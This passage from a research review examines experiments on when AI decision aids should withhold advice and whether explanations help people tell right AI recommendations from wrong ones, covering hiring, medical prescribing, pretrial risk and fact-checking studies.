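The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often the advice must be right to raise accuracy overall. In experiment 1a, right advice raised accuracy by 4.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 10.6, so the two effects cancel when the advice is right 70% of the time. Averaged over the five experiments, right advice added 4.9 points and wrong advice took away 10.4, so one wrong recommendation undid the benefit of about two right ones. Advice that was right 60% of the time would have lowered accuracy overall in four of the five experiments.

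Part of the reason is that about 70% of the unaided decisions were already right, so there were more decisions that wrong advice could make worse than decisions that right advice could correct. Participants also could hardly tell right advice from wrong. If nobody switched away from the advice, the averages imply a hit rate of about 0.17 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.15. People who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as people who followed right advice rated theirs, which suggests that they hadn't noticed a problem.

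Some participants in the last three experiments saw the supposed reasons for the advice, as a heatmap over the words of the CV or as a bar for each criterion. Neither display significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, even without a time limit. Cecil and colleagues suggest that a system could show its advice only when its certainty is above a threshold. Their participants had nothing to lose by a bad decision, though, so real recruiters might check more carefully.

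These experiments forced everyone to answer. In many jobs, a person who is unsure can put off deciding, as when a clinician orders another scan or asks a colleague. Wrong advice may stop her from doing so by making her feel that she knows enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a July 2026 preprint by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always reply "I don't know".

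The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong by picking details so minor that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Answering more often is sensible when good advice is available, and they wanted to rule out that explanation.

Without AI and with no money at stake, participants declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined 1% to 6%. They also gave fewer correct answers with AI (9%, against 28% without it), so the advice must have displaced some correct answers. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

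Financial incentives helped only a little. In the last experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those without AI declined 39% of the time and were right 27% of the time, while those with AI declined 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time. Over the six questions, this works out to an average loss of about 4 cents without AI and about 39 cents with it.

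Having to ask for the advice made almost no difference. With no money at stake, people declined 2% of questions when the AI's answer was behind a button and 1% when it appeared automatically. They pressed the button for more than five questions out of six, so they saw most of the AI's answers anyway.

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show how often having AI makes people worse off, or whether people would stop saying "I don't know" if the advice were usually right. The comparison group also had no AI, which is different from having an AI that sometimes withholds advice.

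Two experiments from the first section provide more direct evidence for withholding. Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions less accurate, and that withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, despite the undertreatment described there. In the Serengeti study, Bondi and colleagues found that people judged photographs significantly better when they saw a note that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

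### Showing only confident advice

The simplest way to withhold doubtful advice is to show advice only when the system's confidence is above a threshold, as in the Serengeti study. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate of the advice users see, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases in which they get advice.

The table below shows an invented example in which a system is right on 820 of 1,000 cases. Its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that recommendations scored around 75% are right about 75% of the time. The last column applies the average effects from the personnel experiments, a gain of 4.9 points from right advice and a loss of 10.4 points from wrong advice.

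| Lowest confidence shown | Coverage | Error rate of shown advice | Wrong advice shown | Right advice withheld | Extra correct decisions compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (show everything) | 100% | 18.0% | 180 | 0 | 22 |
| 60% | 90% | 15.0% | 135 | 55 | 24 |
| 70% | 80% | 12.5% | 100 | 120 | 24 |
| 80% | 60% | 8.3% | 50 | 270 | 22 |
| 90% | 40% | 5.0% | 20 | 440 | 17 |

The best threshold is near 70%, close to the average break-even accuracy in the experiments. Its benefit is surprisingly small, at about two more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything. A threshold of 90% does worse than no threshold at all, even though the remaining advice is excellent. If withholding only removes the weakest recommendations, the case for it is correct but not very important. The case becomes stronger if the system can better choose which recommendations to withhold,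 or if users respond better to the ones they still see.

The threshold in the example can be a bad guide to when to give advice because it ignores how accurate the user is. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, the user is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases with two possible answers, they will disagree in 26. The system will be right in 8 of these and the user in 18. So advice with a well-calibrated confidence of 80% is right only 31% of the time when it contradicts this user, and those are the only times it can change her decision. With a user who is right half the time, the same advice would be right in 80% of disagreements, so a single threshold can't suit both users.

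### Predicting whether advice would help this person

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a policy that takes the user's own answer into account. Users predicted how likely a defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release by committing another crime or failing to appear in court. Noti and Chen examined data from an earlier experiment in which people made a prediction and then always saw an algorithm's. The person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time, and in 32% of those cases, the person made it worse after seeing the algorithm's.

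Their policy is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its inputs are a description of the defendant, the algorithm's risk estimate and the person's first prediction, and its output is whether to show the estimate. They trained it on 6,250 predictions by 250 people, labelling each one "advise" if the algorithm had been more accurate than the person and "do not advise" otherwise.

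They then tested the policy on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. Participants made a first prediction for each defendant and could revise it if the policy showed them the estimate. Otherwise, the first prediction stood. Withholding the estimate could not mislead anyone about that defendant, because the prediction was already final.

In the table, the linear score is one minus the distance between the prediction and what happened, and the quadratic score penalizes large errors more heavily. Acceptance is the share of differing estimates that participants adopted exactly.

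| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than they were | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned policy made the right choice 74% of the time and advised on 37% of cases. People using it did better on both scores than people who always saw the estimate. They also did about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored roughly 0.60 and 0.80, whereas people who get constant advice usually do clearly worse than their adviser. The bottom row, from a policy that knew the outcomes in advance, shows that a better rule for when to advise could still improve results considerably.

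The acceptance figures suggest that people pay more attention to advice when they get less of it, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Among participants who saw estimates at random times, those who saw fewer tended to accept them more often, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The experiment can't show how much of the large gap in acceptance between constant and occasional advice is due to scarcity. Wolczynski and colleagues later found that occasional advice raised acceptance only among people who considered themselves experts and tended to lower it among others.

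Showing estimates less often did not by itself improve people's results in this experiment. People who saw estimates at random times accepted more than twice as many of them as people who always saw them, but they did no better on one score and worse on the other, because they were more willing to accept bad estimates as well as good ones. Showing less advice helps when the advice that remains is also better. If the same increase in acceptance applied to the invented example, the 90% threshold would produce about 37 extra correct decisions per thousand, compared with 22 from showing everything. The figure of 37 combines two unrelated experiments and is only a rough guide, but it shows how much the case for withholding depends on users taking rare advice more seriously.

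Constant advice can also weaken a skill at which users are better than the system. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People working alone did so 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting zero, even in the judgments they made before seeing it, while those advised under the learned policy predicted zero 11% of the time.

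The improvement came with more missed violations. Participants using the learned policy rated 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low risk, against 42% for those who always saw the estimate. But they wrongly rated 23% of the other defendants as high risk, against 38%. If about a third of defendants break their terms, as in these data, that comes to roughly three more missed violations and ten fewer false alarms per hundred defendants. This trade is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, and some courts might think it is. The participants weren't judges, and judges might use the advice differently.

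Two of the researchers behind the 2026 abstention experiment had earlier worked on a policy that also predicts whether the user will accept advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) starts from the observation that advice takes up a user's time even when she rejects it. The paper's program, TeamRules, needs a record of the expert user's past decisions, her confidence in them and whether she accepted advice that contradicted her. From this it estimates p, the chance that she will accept a given piece of contradicting advice. It also estimates q, the chance that the advice is right in this case, and uses a figure α for the burden of dealing with a disagreement, measured in wrong decisions.

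Suppose that there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the program stays silent, she keeps her own answer and is wrong with probability q. If it advises, the expected loss is p·(1 − q) + (1 − p)·q + α. Advising is better when

**p·(2q − 1) > α**

In one example, advice is 70% likely to be right and a disagreement is a tenth as bad as a wrong decision. If the user has an even chance of accepting the advice, the left-hand side is 0.20 and the program should advise. If she accepts such advice only one time in five, the left-hand side is 0.08 and the program should stay silent, although the advice is just as good. This rule is related to the value-of-information rule in decision theory.

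TeamRules also tailors the advice itself to the expert. It learns if-then rules by randomly adding, dropping and replacing them, mostly keeping the changes that lower the expected loss. It shows each recommendation with a confidence figure, the share of past cases in which the rule was right. Because experts tend to accept confident advice, the program looks for rules that are both accurate and convincing in the cases this expert handles poorly.

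Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules, which withholds some of its advice, on simulated experts who assessed heart disease, loan applications and staff departures. One simulated expert diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was almost certain of every diagnosis. TeamRules gave 65% of its contradicting advice on women, although most patients were men. An ordinary model that advised on every case disagreed with the expert more often and was right less often when it did. When disagreements counted against the team's result, the team using this model did worse than the expert alone. Across the tests, TeamRules added the most value and avoided the losses that other designs caused.

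This has not been shown to work with real experts, and the simulation omits an ability that is important to the choice between withholding and argument: the expert cannot catch an error by examining the reasons for the advice. Her acceptance depends only on how confident she and the program are, so at any given levels of confidence she is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. A user who could examine the reasons and catch errors would gain from some of the advice that TeamRules withholds.

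### Withholding advice that is certainly right

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, argue that a system should sometimes withhold even perfect advice. If a car warns its driver about her garage walls every evening, she may learn to ignore a warning that matters, a problem known as alert fatigue. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the user's engagement, the probability that she follows the next piece of advice.

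At each step the user faces a familiar or an unfamiliar case. In the standard setting, without help, she is always right on familiar cases and right on 30% of unfamiliar ones. The advice is never wrong. Her engagement changes after each step according to what happened. The table starts from an engagement of 0.5 and uses the standard rate of change.

| What happens | Engagement afterwards |
|---|---|
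| The system advises and she would have been right anyway | 0.35 |
| The system advises and its advice saves her from a mistake | 0.65 |
| The system advises, she ignores it and is wrong | 0.65 |
| The system is silent and she is right | 0.50 |
| The system is silent and she is wrong | 0.65 |

In the model, only needless advice lowers engagement. Five needless recommendations in a row reduce a fully engaged user's engagement to about 0.17. If an unfamiliar case comes next, she has only a 42% chance of getting it right, even with the correct answer on her screen. The planner can't observe her engagement directly, so it estimates it from the cases and from whether she was right. It then plans several steps ahead and chooses the action with the best expected results. Interrupting her carries no built-in penalty, because needless advice does harm only by leading to later mistakes.

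In the standard simulations, the planned policy advised about half the time and produced 86.6% correct decisions, compared with 83.6% for constant advice and 65.1% for no advice. Its advantage over constant advice depends on the familiar cases being very easy. When the user was right on 90% of them, the advantage shrank to about two points, and at 80% the best policy was to advise every time.

The assumptions also rule out much of what makes doubtful advice hard to handle. Advice in the model is never wrong, so following it can't do harm, and the model gives no reason to withhold dubious advice, only redundant advice. Withholding advice never lowers engagement either. If the modelled user then makes a mistake, she becomes keener to listen, whereas a real user might be annoyed or stop expecting help. The modelled user can tell what she would have decided without the advice, which people often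 can't. The system finds out after every decision whether she was right, which can take weeks in a hospital. Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model on people, so its three-point gain follows from the assumptions and has not been measured.

### Confident errors and lost advice

A threshold stops a wrong recommendation only if the system's confidence in it is low. In the invented example, where the confidence scores match actual accuracy, the strictest threshold still lets through 20 wrong recommendations and withholds 440 right ones. Real systems can do much worse. In one of the TeamRules simulations, which counted a missed case of heart disease as three times as bad as a false diagnosis, the ordinary model's contradicting advice had an average confidence of 96% but was right 34% of the time. TeamRules did little better, with 87% confidence and 35% accuracy, though it added more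 value because its advice prevented more missed cases. Almost any reasonable threshold would have let most of this advice through.

Language models present the same difficulty in text. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but Step 3.5 Flash said she drove a Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical and resourceful nature. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three leading models what she drove in July 2026, one said a scooter, one named a different Toyota, and one said she had no car of her own. A system could not have told from the tone of any single answer that the answer was wrong.

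One reply is that a system can better decide when to withhold advice if it uses more than its own confidence. The learned policy in the release experiment used the person's first prediction, and it chose correctly far more often than chance. The four models' answers about Monica's car contradicted one another, so a system that compared them would have had a reason to withhold its advice. These methods let fewer confident errors through, but they don't stop them all, and the learned policy was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

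Withholding right advice also doesn't always cause a mistake, because users are often right without it. At the average rates in the personnel experiments, withholding does more good than harm if the system withholds fewer than about two right recommendations for every wrong one. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% withholds 65 right recommendations and 35 wrong ones, which is just worth it, but raising it from 70% to 80% withholds another 150 right and 50 wrong, which is not. A user who is weaker at the task loses more when good advice is withheld, so the threshold should be lower for her.

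A system that always advises also shows its confident errors, but users may accept them more readily from a system that seldom advises. In the release experiment, acceptance roughly doubled when advice was occasional. In the invented example, a 90% threshold gives similar coverage and cuts the wrong recommendations from 180 to 20, so total harm would still fall substantially even if acceptance doubled. If the system's confidence scores are poor, the number of errors might hardly fall, and the extra trust would make each one more damaging. Withholding can't protect the user from confident errors, and she can catch them only if she can check the advice she sees.

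## Whether arguments help people tell good advice from bad

A user who sees the reasons for a recommendation may check them, or she may just find the recommendation more convincing. If she checks them, her hit rate (the share of good recommendations she accepts) should rise by more than her false-alarm rate (the share of bad ones she accepts). If the reasons only make her more willing to agree, both rates should rise together.

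### Persuading and informing

Suppose the recommendations a system doubts are right half the time, and a clinician reads an explanation with each one (the numbers here are invented). She finds the explanation convincing for 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the recommendation is right to 67%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 25%, so the explanations help her decide when to follow the advice. But if she finds 80% of explanations convincing for right and wrong advice alike, the chance stays at 50% whether or not an explanation convinces her. If convincing explanations still make her more likely to agree, they influence her decisions without helping her tell right advice from wrong.

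An argument helps a user tell good advice from bad only if it tends to look worse to her when the advice is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if it reads as coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and useful if it helps people achieve their goal, such as making accurate decisions. An explanation can be plausible and faithful without helping the user judge the advice. For example, if a model mistakes a scar for an infection and the explanation accurately lists the features behind that mistake, a clinician may find the list as convincing as one behind a correct diagnosis.

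### Medical students and a language model's reasons

The most directly relevant experiment is in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In it, 257 students in the fourth to sixth years of a Chinese medical school each worked through 15 cases, making 3,855 decisions in total. The paper calls these decisions diagnoses, but the students were judging which of five drugs to prescribe. For each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, predicted how much the AI's advice would sharpen her view, saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities.

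The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that was right on 73.4% of the 817 questions in the test bank. The students were right on 61.7% of a set of warm-up questions. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. In each format, half the students also read a paragraph of medical reasoning. The table shows the average probability that students finally assigned to the correct drug.

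| What students saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |
| Both formats, unexplained | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Both formats, explained | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighting these effects by how often the AI was right gives a net gain of 3.3 points. The introduction to *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points and a net gain of 3.2. With the same weighting, however, those effects would give a net gain of only 1.9. The draft's table has 6.3 and 4.9, so the smaller effects are probably a mistake.

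The averages include many cases in which student and AI agreed from the start, so the disagreements are more informative. When a student first favored a wrong drug and the AI recommended the right one, explanations raised the final probability she gave the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. When she first favored the right drug and the AI recommended a wrong one, explanations lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%.

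If we treat these figures as rough switching rates, the hit rate rises from 0.75 to 0.88 and the false-alarm rate from 0.64 to 0.79, an increase of about 14 points in each. (The false-alarm rates are somewhat too high, because students had not put all their points on the right drug to begin with.) Discrimination, d′, barely changes, from about 0.3 to 0.4, while the bias towards accepting advice roughly doubles, from −0.5 to −1.0. This pattern is very close to that of the invented arguments in the first section that merely persuade. The students still gained overall, but only because the AI knew more than they did, so agreeing with it more often helped them.

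Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student would have to believe the AI was for her change of mind to make sense. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the four wrong drugs and μ is its accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

**odds after advice = odds before advice × 4μ / (1 − μ)**

If a student thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being the right choice, and an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it, she should raise her estimate to about 82%. If she raises it to 90%, she is treating the AI as right 84% of the time. Students who saw no explanation behaved on average as if the AI were 83.9% accurate in cases where it was right and 75.8% accurate in cases where it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. So the students overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations added about four points whether the AI was right or wrong.

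Khanna and colleagues explain this by arguing that a language model composes its reasoning from the case and its chosen answer, without access to the truth, so it should write as fluently for a wrong drug as for a right one. That is an assumption of their model, and the main evidence for it is how the students behaved. They also make the stronger claim that explanations left students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased changes of mind nearly three times as much after wrong advice as after right advice. But students disagreed with the wrong advice more often at first, so more of them could change their minds. Among students who initially disagreed, explanations increased changes of mind equally after right and wrong advice, which supports the weaker claim that explanations didn't help students tell the two apart.

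### The same results for doubtful advice

The net gain of 3.3 points depends on the advice being right 73% of the time, and doubtful advice is right less often. The next table shows the students' results reweighted for less accurate advice. The row for no advice is estimated from their first answers, with about 56% on the correct drug for questions the AI got right and 29% for questions it got wrong.

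| What students saw | AI right 73% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 43% | 37% |
| One drug | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| One drug, explained | 72% | 51% | 34% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 70% | 52% | 36% |

Explanations clearly help in the first column and make almost no difference in the second. In the third, every format except the unexplained probabilities does worse than no advice. The calculation assumes that students would respond to doubtful advice as they did to ordinary advice, and that a student who learned that the AI was withholding advice would keep her first answer. Still, it suggests that explanations of this kind add least when the advice is doubtful, which is the case that matters most for this report. It also counts against withholding advice,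 because students who know less than the AI still score seven to nine points higher with advice that is right only half the time than with no advice.

Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who knew a fair amount but weren't sure of it. When Khanna and colleagues split the sample by accuracy and confidence, accurate but unconfident students lost 12.4 points when wrong advice was explained and gained only 3.6 when right advice was explained. Inaccurate but confident students lost 3.7 points and gained 14.9. This analysis was exploratory, and the interaction between explanation, accuracy and confidence was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it complicates the earlier point that weak advice is most useful to people who are nearly undecided, because those people are also easy to talk into a mistake.

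Khanna and colleagues conclude that systems should explain selectively, and they estimate that explaining only to weaker students would produce a 43% larger gain than explaining to everyone. The arithmetic doesn't seem to support this. Their gain of 4.7 points is an average over only the weaker half of the students. Averaged over all the students, it is about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining to everyone. They also propose explaining only when the AI is highly confident. GPT-4o was right on 74.4% of those questions, hardly more than its overall rate, so its confidence would have been a poor guide to which advice was doubtful.

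### When checking is cheaper than working alone

The students' explanations were hard to check, because a student needed to know the cholesterol targets to catch a mistake in a paragraph about them. Older research suggests that a different kind of explanation can reduce over-reliance.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's advice is worth the effort. A user can accept the advice without checking it, do the task herself, or use the explanation to check the advice. She weighs what each option is likely to achieve against the effort it takes. They point out that in many earlier experiments, checking the advice was no easier than doing the task. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question takes about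 as much work as reading the passage.

In this invented example, a right answer is worth 10 units of effort to the user, and the advice is right 60% of the time. Except in the last row, she finds the right answer 95% of the time when she works carefully, whether alone or by checking the explanation. Each entry is the expected reward minus the effort.

| Case | Accept unread | Work alone | Check the explanation |
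|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (effort 2), explanation no quicker (2) | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Laborious task (6), quick explanation (2) | 6 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Laborious task (6), slow explanation (6) | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Laborious task (6), slow explanation (6), reward doubled | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Ambiguous case (2), quick explanation (2), careful work right 65% of the time | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

On the easy task she does the work with or without an explanation, so an explanation can't reduce her over-reliance. On the laborious task she accepts the advice without checking it unless the explanation is quick to check or the stakes are higher. If she believes the system is right 90% of the time, accepting its advice unchecked is worth 9 to her, which is more than checking is worth in any of the rows with the ordinary reward. Overrating an AI, as the medical students did, therefore makes checking seem not worth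 the effort. A warning that a particular recommendation is doubtful should encourage her to check it, provided she believes the warning.

The researchers tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations didn't affect over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, and reduced it more when the explanations were easier to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

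These results refuted the view, common at the time, that explanations don't reduce over-reliance unless something forces people to think. But a maze is an unusually favorable task, because anyone with enough patience can confirm that a path leads to the exit. A clinician may be unable to identify a shadow on an X-ray even after studying it for an hour.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied that sort of difficulty. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and say whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI displayed its answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The biographies took similar effort to read, but some left more room for disagreement. The researchers scored this by the share of people, *a*, who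 chose the most popular answer when they had no AI:

**difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8**

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people are guessing among the five professions. It is 0.2 if 84% choose the same answer and 0.6 if 52% do. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

Participants who saw highlights agreed with the AI's mistakes less often on easy biographies. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights were associated with slightly more agreement. The interaction was significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), so the evidence for it is moderate. At every level of difficulty, people who saw the AI's wrong answer agreed with it more often than people who had no AI, even when they also saw highlights. Because the researchers analysed only the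 AI's mistakes, the experiment can't show how highlights affected the hit rate.

The two experiments seem to disagree about hard tasks because their tasks are hard in different ways. A hard maze takes more work but still has a definite answer, as in the second row of the table. A hard biography is ambiguous, as in the last row, where careful work doesn't reliably find the answer and the user may as well accept the advice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a person who is unsure of the answer has nothing to compare the AI's reasons with.

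### Knowledge, trust and evidence

Vasconcelos and Zhang used simple or simulated AIs with correspondingly simple explanations. Since then, researchers have tested fluent reasoning from language models and looked more closely at what users do with it.

The earlier case for argumentation relied partly on users who know something the system doesn't, such as the clinician who remembers an older scan with the same shadow. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing the reasoning helps such users. They had 752 participants predict whether a company would hire each of 40 job candidates. For the first 20, both the participants and the AI, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the candidate's scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted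 for more than either of the other scores, and were told that the AI didn't have it. For each candidate, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then predicted again.

One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of reasoning, and one saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. Once participants had the extra score, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with one line, and 81.7% with three. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 points with no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with one line and 15.0 with three.

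Participants therefore used what they knew, but they used less of it when the AI gave reasons. The loss may be a little smaller than it looks, because the reasons also slightly raised agreement with the AI in the first 20 decisions, when agreeing was a good idea, and so left participants less room to improve. A more telling result is that three arguments for a recommendation worked no differently from one. None of the arguments helped participants with the fact the AI had missed.

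The same explanation can also help and harm a user at once. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI. Some of them saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers counted switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, so the study covers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

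Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more switches to wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on switches to right advice. The link between explanations and holding the AI responsible is a problem for the argument that giving reasons keeps a decision with the person who answers for it. The researchers varied only the explanations, though, so the links from beliefs about competence and responsibility to switching are correlations and may have other causes.

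An experiment in which people could read the evidence as well as the AI's reasons gave a more hopeful result. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. They could use the AI's verdict or opt for more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted. The third read only a restatement of the verdict and the score.

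| Text with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Treating these rates as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 1.0 in every group. This d′ isn't comparable with the students' figure, because participants didn't first give a verdict of their own. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with about 70 people in each, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few points.

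People who got no reasons did as well as the others but opened the documents far more often. Reasons seem to have reduced reading without improving judgment, which is acceptable if the reasons describe the documents accurately. People who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Because every group had documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim, far longer than a naval officer has to respond to an approaching missile.

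### What makes an argument worth showing

Being able to check an argument matters more than its length or fluency, but users differ in what they can check. Anyone who can read the documents on a screen can check them. The explanations given to the medical students used facts that a specialist could verify quickly but a fourth-year student might have to accept without checking. So "explained advice" is too broad a category to test, and an experiment with students or online workers may underestimate how well experts would do, or overestimate it if experts are more impressed by reasons in the language of their own field.

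Two-sided arguments have not been tested much. The closest these experiments came was the explained version of the two-drug advice, which gave reasons for both drugs. For a 68-year-old man with an old heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, GPT-4o put 70% on atorvastatin and 30% on fenofibrate. It wrote that fenofibrate is especially effective against high triglycerides, but that statins should come first. Because this objection to preferring atorvastatin came with an answer, a student who had no view of her own had little reason to keep it in mind.

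When the advice was wrong, explained two-drug advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and explained one-drug advice lowered it by 3.1. Khanna and colleagues think the explanations turned an honest statement of uncertainty into false confidence. That is possible, but the standard errors on the two effects are 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A fair test of two-sided arguments would present the strongest objection without rebutting it and measure whether users reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

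Telling users about the doubt has worked better when the message is simple. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities put 18.2% on the correct drug when the AI was wrong, while those who saw a single recommendation put 10.4% on it. When the AI was right, the students who saw probabilities did 3.3 points worse. These effects cancel out at the AI's ordinary accuracy, but when advice is right half the time, showing probabilities is about two points better.

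Explaining where the doubt comes from is harder. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing the energy that went into building it. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. The reasons given for the verdict were that the claim came from a misquotation and that, according to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. The reasons given for the uncertainty were a list of phrases that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. One phrase had lowered it because its words matched the claim, although the sentence it came from denied the claim. This explanation may describe the model accurately, but it gives readers no information about windmills. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations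 that identify an unsettled fact and how to settle it.

### Doubt the user can resolve and doubt she can't

The cases where a system doubts its advice are often the ones users find hardest to check. The students' results imply that their first choice was right about 61% of the time on questions the AI got right, but only about 32% of the time on questions it got wrong. The Serengeti photographs in the first section showed a similar overlap between human and AI errors. Arguments can't do much for users who don't know the answer themselves, because spotting the flaw in an argument takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

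But a system can also doubt its recommendation because it lacks a fact that the user has or can easily get. The hiring experiment centered on such a fact, and participants who knew it improved their decisions by at least 15 points even while reading reasoning that didn't account for it. A system designed to give arguments in this situation would state what is missing and ask the user about it. Chen and colleagues propose studying AIs that ask users for what they know before making a recommendation, but they didn't test one.

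Users who can't resolve the doubt themselves may still be able to find out more. The fact-checkers could ask for more research, and did for 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones. The medical students had to divide their points among five drugs immediately. A clinician who reads that the evidence for pneumonia is conflicting may be no better at guessing the diagnosis, but she can order another scan.

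## How people respond when the system stays silent

When a system withholds advice, a user who knows about the system may draw conclusions from its silence, and the silence may change how she treats later advice. Her position therefore differs from that of a user who has no system, yet the case for withholding usually assumes that she decides as well as she would have alone.

### Deciding after the system defers

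In the acute respiratory failure experiment, each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI score and the other 134 to see a notice of deferral in place of the withheld scores. The table covers only the judgments affected by withholding, where nearly all the hidden scores were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without the condition | Left untreated with the condition |
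|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Notice of deferral | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores raised accuracy by 5 points, but accuracy was still 7 points below the unaided level. That gap was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was.

Only patients who did not have the condition benefited. Most of their hidden scores were too high, and withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level seen when clinicians worked unaided. For patients who had the condition, most of the hidden scores were too low, but clinicians who saw no score missed as many of these patients as clinicians who saw a falsely reassuring one.

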